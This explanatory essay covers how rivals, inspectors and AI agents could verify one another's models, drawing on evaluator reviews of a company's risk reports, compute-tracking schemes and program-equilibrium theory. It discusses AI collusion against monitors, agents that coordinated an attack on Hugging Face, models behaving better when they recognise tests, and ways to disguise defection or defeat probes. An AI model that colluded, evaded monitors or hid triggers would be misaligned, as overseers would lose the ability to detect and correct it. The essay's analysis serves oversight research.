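Companies won't usually show a competitor their internal evidence, but some now show it to METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside those companies. An evaluator that sees internal evidence from several rivals can tell each of them, and the public, something about the others without revealing their secrets.

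Anthropic gives its own account of the risks in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The section on misalignment claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an assessment of the models' behaviour and internals. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

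*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models become more capable.

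They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The limitations Anthropic lists in its own report help explain why this doubt is serious. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, or they might be misaligned only in situations that are hard to find. Each of these would raise the risk but leave most of the test results unchanged, so readers might not be able to tell from the report whether the risk is low or high.

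The internal version did change the reviewers' minds about Anthropic's monitoring. It contained examples, withheld from the public, that made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor or government that read only the published report would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It also said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

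In November, METR published two reports, based on wider access, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

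A foreign government that reads these reviews gets METR's conclusions without most of the evidence, and the company chose METR as the evaluator. The government has good reason to want more, but even the people who saw all the redacted material couldn't settle what it meant.

### What inspectors of an AI agreement would check

Two governments that agreed to limit AI would each have to assume that the other might cheat, and neither would want to hand over the weights of its best models. Verification proposals therefore focus on what an inspector can count or recompute. Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after the DeepMind model.

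Its starting point is that large training runs need a lot of specialised chips. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (100 billion) × (15 trillion) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

Training a model with 9 × 10^24 operations would take about 260,000 days on one chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a developer would need something like 10,000 chips to finish in 26 days. Shavit proposed tracking such chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly assemble a data centre.

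Inspectors would then have to learn what the declared chips were doing. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights in its memory, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single weight changes but doesn't reveal the weights. The developer also keeps a record of each training run, including its data and checkpoints. To check the record, an inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

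Inspectors needn't examine every chip. If a country used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This works only if the list of chips is complete and the chips' records are hard to fake, so the supply chain and hardware security both matter.

Hashes can also show which model is running. Suppose both governments have approved a model after testing it. An inspector could compare the hash of the weights on a server with that of the approved model, or rerun a sample of logged requests and check that the answers match. Without such checks, a country could submit a harmless model for testing and then run a different one.

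None of these checks requires knowing a model's aims. An agreement that banned "models with hostile aims" would need a detector for such aims, and a developer with the weights could train its model until the detector no longer flagged it. The two sides would also have to agree on what the detector's results meant. METR and Anthropic were cooperating and still found several interpretations of the same evidence. Rival governments would have strong reasons to prefer different interpretations, so they are much more likely to agree on a number of chips than on a model's aims.

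A country could comply fully with limits on computing power and still train a dangerous model. These limits also become looser over time, as better algorithms and distillation get more ability out of the same number of operations. An agreement would have to lower its limits or combine them with behavioural tests, which are less reliable if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Verification would at least ensure that the tested model was the one in use.

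### Which gaps more access would close

| What a rival wants to know | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can be made to do a particular thing | Queries, though failing to get it proves little |
| How the network is built, and which parts affect a known behaviour | Weights |
| Which model, filters and hidden instructions customers get | Access to the builder's servers |
| Where a habit came from | Training data and checkpoints |
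| How well the builder's safeguards work in practice | Internal monitoring records |
| How far good behaviour depends on recognising a test | Weights, which give only a rough answer |
| Whether a hidden trigger or aim exists that no search has found | No known method is enough |

The first five gaps are mostly matters of permission, money and trust, but the builder faces the last two as well. A rival that obtained everything Anthropic has would therefore be as uncertain about Claude as Anthropic is. Anthropic is much less uncertain than a customer, but it still can't rule out that Claude has a hidden aim.

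Access would also help a rival judge whether a builder is describing its own knowledge honestly, even if the rival doesn't completely understand the network. Jurkovic and colleagues needed only an unredacted report to see that Anthropic's unpublished examples made its monitoring look worse than the published ones did. The August report disclosed a problem that Anthropic itself had missed for eleven months, a gap in one of the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. An outsider with the logs could have looked for that gap without examining the network's internals.

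## Whether AI agents could read one another

An AI agent that makes a deal with another company's agent is in much the same position as a rival government, because it has to predict a system it didn't build. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any person, could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. He says people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code. In a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that want different things, he thinks the natural outcome is that the 20 cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

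His example is an AI that checks another AI's designs for tiny machines. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that would kill everyone. If he is right, people can't stay safe just by having AIs watch each other.

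Researchers have proved a good deal about when programs that read each other will cooperate, but almost all of it concerns programs a few lines long.

### Programs that read each other

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
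| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) modifies the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

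The same method supports many other outcomes, some of them unfair. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). One player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, the first averages 3.8 and the second 1.8. The second accepts this because any change to its program would trigger permanent defection and leave it with 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the ability to read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

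Requiring an exact match is also very brittle, since one extra space in the other program causes defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. It studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

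When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, which looks like a vicious circle. But they do cooperate, for the following reason:

1. If anyone can prove that the second FairBot cooperates, the first will find the proof and cooperate. The same holds the other way round.
2. So if "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate. The proof system can establish this from the text of the two programs.
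3. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, applies to any statement X. If a proof system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.
4. The system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem is surprising because it means that a consistent system of this kind can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can prove.

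FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true things. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Its main weakness, according to Barasz and colleagues, is that it cooperates with programs that would have cooperated even if it had defected, which would have got it 5. They designed another program, PrudentBot, to exploit such programs.

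The outcome depends on which proof a program looks for. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. By the argument above, two copies of it will find a proof of mutual defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the other, more trusting program loses by cooperating.

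A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

### Simulating instead of proving

A simpler idea is for a program to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability and simulate and copy the other the rest of the time.

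Suppose each program has a 10% chance of stopping the chain of simulations. The chain then ends after ten steps on average, and only about one in 200 chains goes beyond 50. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 3.

A program that always defects against this one gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Defecting only occasionally doesn't help an opponent either, unless this program's chance of cooperating outright is more than one third.

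Two programs can cooperate even if their designers didn't agree on a method in advance. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself doesn't cooperate with either of them.

Simulation becomes much harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program has two others to simulate. If each program cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates both others, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the tenth round would have an average of more than 350. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a hydra.

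### When the program is a neural network

Joey Marcellino objected on LessWrong that the "source code" of a superintelligence is likely to be a neural network, and that it isn't clear anyone, however clever, could prove much about one with a feasible amount of computation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, agree that proving things about a large network may be difficult or impossible. One commenter guessed in reply to Marcellino that superintelligences would eventually stop being neural networks. That may be so, but it doesn't help agents built with today's methods.

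The theory may not need literal proofs. Filan sees them as a model of agents with accurate beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds for beliefs. Oesterheld agrees with this reading but says the mathematics differs somewhat from how it would work in practice. Yudkowsky's claim also allows for uncertainty, because it is about reasoning over probability distributions of code.

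Simulation avoids the objection more directly, because an agent can run a network without understanding it. But it would need the other agent's weights, instructions, memory and tools. Each step in the chain would require running a whole agent, which might take hours for a difficult decision. The simulated agent also must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real game, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test.

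Duclaux and colleagues draw the same comparison and prove a theorem about it. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action the first player wants. Then reading has no effect on which outcomes are stable, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. So an agent gains nothing from knowing a great deal about another if a defector could show it exactly the same things.

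### How good a reading has to be

In an invented example with the same payoffs, two agents each intend to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Each reads the other correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. An agent that misreads the other takes it for a defector and defects.

| What happens | Chance | A's payoff | Contribution to A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
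| Both read correctly | 81% | 3 | 2.43 |
| Only A reads correctly | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Only B reads correctly | 9% | 5 | 0.45 |
| Both misread | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |

Each agent averages 2.89, which is only slightly less than the 3 they would get with perfect reading.

Suppose one of them becomes a defector in disguise. If its disguise works with probability f, it averages 5f + 1 × (1 − f) = 1 + 4f. This is more than 2.89 only if f is above about 47%, so disguise lowers its average if the reader catches more than about 53% of disguised defectors.

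This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because f is the success rate of the best disguise the defector can find. If a disguise chosen at random fools the reader once in 1,000 attempts, the reader will do very well in ordinary tests. But a defector with its own copy of the reader can try thousands of disguises in private, keep one that works and use it every time. It would then average 5. Whether a reader is good enough depends less on its average accuracy than on whether others can practise against it.

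### Cooperation with only partial information

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs that get only partial information about each other. Each of their eight programs received a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with was high enough. The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removed.

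Cooperation appeared suddenly as the amount of information increased. When programs required 80% confidence, no equilibrium was fully cooperative until the information removed 48% of the uncertainty. From that point on, every simulated population ended up cooperating. When programs required only 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, or 7% if the information was about the programs' text rather than their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full information. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, but the pattern suggests a small increase in what agents can see might change their behaviour a lot.

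In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduced what each agent learns about the other to a single number that measures how differently the two make the decision at hand. In their simplest example, each agent picks a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. The reported difference is the true gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

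If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.8 in order to defect more often. The gap between them is now 0.2, so A cooperates 60% of the time, but B's cooperation also drops, to 80%. In the paper's version of the game, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, and A's average falls from 3 to 2.8. With a payoff of 5, A's average would rise to 3.12 and cooperation would break down. Whether similarity supports cooperation therefore depends on how the noise in the measure compares with the gain from defecting.

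They proved that, with the right measure, one number can support every outcome that full access to the other program can. But neural networks that started from random weights and learned by responding to each other generally ended up defecting. The networks partially cooperated only after being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

Similarity can also mislead. If two agents run the same model but only one has been instructed to cheat, comparing their weights would show no difference.

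Agents may also have good reasons to hide things. An agent that handed over all its weights could reveal its weaknesses, its owner's secrets and the worst deal it would accept. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied programs that disclose private information only if certain conditions are met, such as the other program disclosing its own. They show that this can, in some cases, avoid the losses that private information usually causes. Conditional disclosure makes honest agents more willing to share information, but somebody still has to check that the information is true.

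### Language models as readers

Language models can already read short programs quite well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and strategy names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Current models would probably do better than these 2025 ones, though none of the programs was written to fool a reader.

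In a second experiment, the researchers had agents based on Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote code meant mainly to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

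The results were less reassuring when the researchers used the average payoffs to model how a population would change over the long run as more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over completely. After the first round, the programs made less use of the opponent's code, and the agents mostly adapted to how earlier games had gone. Reading an opponent's code may therefore matter most when agents meet for the first time or only once.

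*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary English. One player sees the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and applied the decider's. Among nine strategies, the winner shared only with strategies that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Sharing required little sacrifice in this game, because a player gained about as much from receiving one share as it lost by giving five.

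A reader can recognize a plain-language strategy even after it has been reworded, whereas a check for exact copies would fail. Glass notes that the drawback is an occasional misreading of a cooperative strategy. The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a player might publish one strategy and follow another. That was impossible here because Claude carried out each strategy from the same document that the others read.

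Contests between human-written programs show that reading an opponent's code can work badly when players are free to mislead. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Oesterheld recalls another early contest in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner included those words but defected anyway.

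### Showing a true face

An agent that wants others to trust it can make itself easier to read in several ways. Each needs some protection against agents that show one thing and do another.

An AI agent could delegate a decision to a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that others can inspect and test such code, and sometimes verify it mathematically, whereas a network's weights are opaque. Two agents could trade without understanding each other's networks if each put its payment under the control of a 20-line program that either releases both payments together or returns both.

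An agent could deceive its partner by showing one program and running another. In a comment quoted in *Proof of Collusion*, a speculative post about cooperation between future AIs, Nisan Stiennon describes an agent that shows its partner FairBot, claims it as its own source code, and defects once the partner has cooperated. Preventing this requires the program that others read to be the one that controls the outcome. In Tennenholtz's original set-up, a shared computer runs both programs. A bank or another trusted third party could run them when the outcome is a payment.

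This works only for decisions that a short program can make. Such a program can release money when a file arrives, but it can't determine whether the file contains good research unless it uses a neural network, which brings back the original problem. An agent could also keep a promise about the payment but cheat in some way that the program doesn't control.

For larger commitments, two agents could build a successor together and hand their resources over to it. *AGI Ruin* includes a version of this in which the designer of the tiny machines hides the code of a new superintelligence in its design. A clever enough checker could see that the new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Neither agent has to read the other, since each only needs to trust what they have built. They could check the training by repeating parts of it, as in Shavit's scheme.

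An agent might still slip in data that gives the successor a hidden trigger, and repeating the training would reproduce the trigger. It could also hold back some resources and keep acting for itself. To prevent that, the successor would have to take control of all the resources at the same moment, and both sides would need to know what those resources were. If the successor were an ordinary neural network, they also couldn't be sure what they had built. They could use a more readable design, such as a weight-sparse model, but it would take much more computing power.

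A neutral inspector could examine both agents and report only a verdict or a similarity score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply the similarity score they use. This would protect each side's secrets, and the inspector could use tools that need white-box access, such as natural language autoencoders. It could also keep its methods private and limit how often anyone may submit an agent, so that a defector couldn't practise disguises on it. This is an advantage over letting agents inspect each other, because the success of a disguise depends heavily on practice.

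The inspector has to be honest and competent, though, and even then an agent with a well-hidden backdoor could pass. Its owner could also submit one set of weights and run another.

Attestation is meant to stop that kind of swap. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, the other side can check that they are the ones the inspector examined. Stiennon suggests combining enclaves with audits of the factories that make the chips, because someone who controls the hardware could forge the signature. The statement would also have to cover the agent's instructions and tools, because the same weights can behave very differently with another prompt.

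An attested hash identifies a network without explaining it, but that might sometimes be enough. Two agents could run the same model with the same instructions and cooperate only if their signed hashes match. This is Tennenholtz's exact-copy program applied to neural networks, and it needs no interpretability. Each owner could test its own copy to learn how the other agent was likely to behave. The arrangement would be as brittle as the original, since a single changed weight would end the cooperation, but the owners could agree on a list of acceptable versions. A hidden trigger in the shared model would remain a danger, especially if one of the owners had built it.

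*Proof of Collusion* describes hypothetical agents that use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. An agent could then prove that its weights guarantee cooperation while keeping the weights secret. But it would first need an ordinary proof of that guarantee, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large network.

Two agents might also read each other's activations directly if they represent concepts in similar ways. They might, since separately trained vision models all seem to develop curve detectors. OpenAI's bridges between sparse and dense models also show that a fairly simple map can translate activations, at least between networks that researchers trained together. An agent could run the same texts through both networks, learn a map from the other's activations to its own, and then recognise the other's concepts as it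 would its own.

Sharing activations could be much faster than translating everything into words, and it could convey concepts that no human language has a word for. But on its own it offers very little protection against deception. An agent could send invented activations, so the reader would need attested hardware to know they were real. A map between agents' representations that was learned from ordinary text might fail on the rare thoughts that matter most. An agent could also train itself until its activations looked cooperative to the reader, much as researchers have trained models to defeat probes. Shared representations would help agents that already have good reasons to be honest, but they would be a poor way to find out whether an agent has such reasons.

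### Legible to each other but not to people

People could also use some of these methods. A person can read a 20-line payment program or hire a neutral inspector. Oesterheld mentions that institutions already make themselves partly readable to one another through laws, constitutions and public commitments. So Yudkowsky's argument doesn't imply that AIs would always have to leave people out. Whether they do depends on whether they come to rely on methods that people can't check, such as exchanging activations.

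A commenter on *Proof of Collusion* expects formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard, and adds that if it became practical, it would also make AI much easier to keep safe. The second point is a good reply if people get the verification tools at the same time as AIs do, but it is weaker if only an AI can use them, because people would then have to trust the AI's account of what it found.

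Collusion is a problem when a company uses one AI to monitor another. Suppose the monitor and the agent it watches would both benefit if the monitor kept quiet, but each is tempted to report the other. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the bad outcome for the company. Everything that helps two trading agents trust each other also helps these two collude, and the effect may appear suddenly past a certain threshold.

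Agents don't need to read each other's code to work together against their instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated by leaving messages, and keeping weights secret would not have prevented this. Duclaux and colleagues note that some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

A monitor has to see what the agent is doing, so a company can't make everything opaque. But it can let the monitor read the agent without letting the agent read the monitor. The theorem about undetectable changes applies to each player separately. If the agent can't tell a monitor that reports from one that keeps quiet, it can't make its cooperation depend on the monitor's silence. In a single game with these payoffs, the monitor then does better by reporting, and no stable deal between them exists.

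That protection weakens if an agent meets the same monitors repeatedly, since it can learn which ones report it. It also weakens if the monitor is a copy of the agent, because the agent can guess what the monitor will do by considering what it would do itself. A company could therefore change monitors often, hide the reports from the agents and choose monitors from a different family of models.
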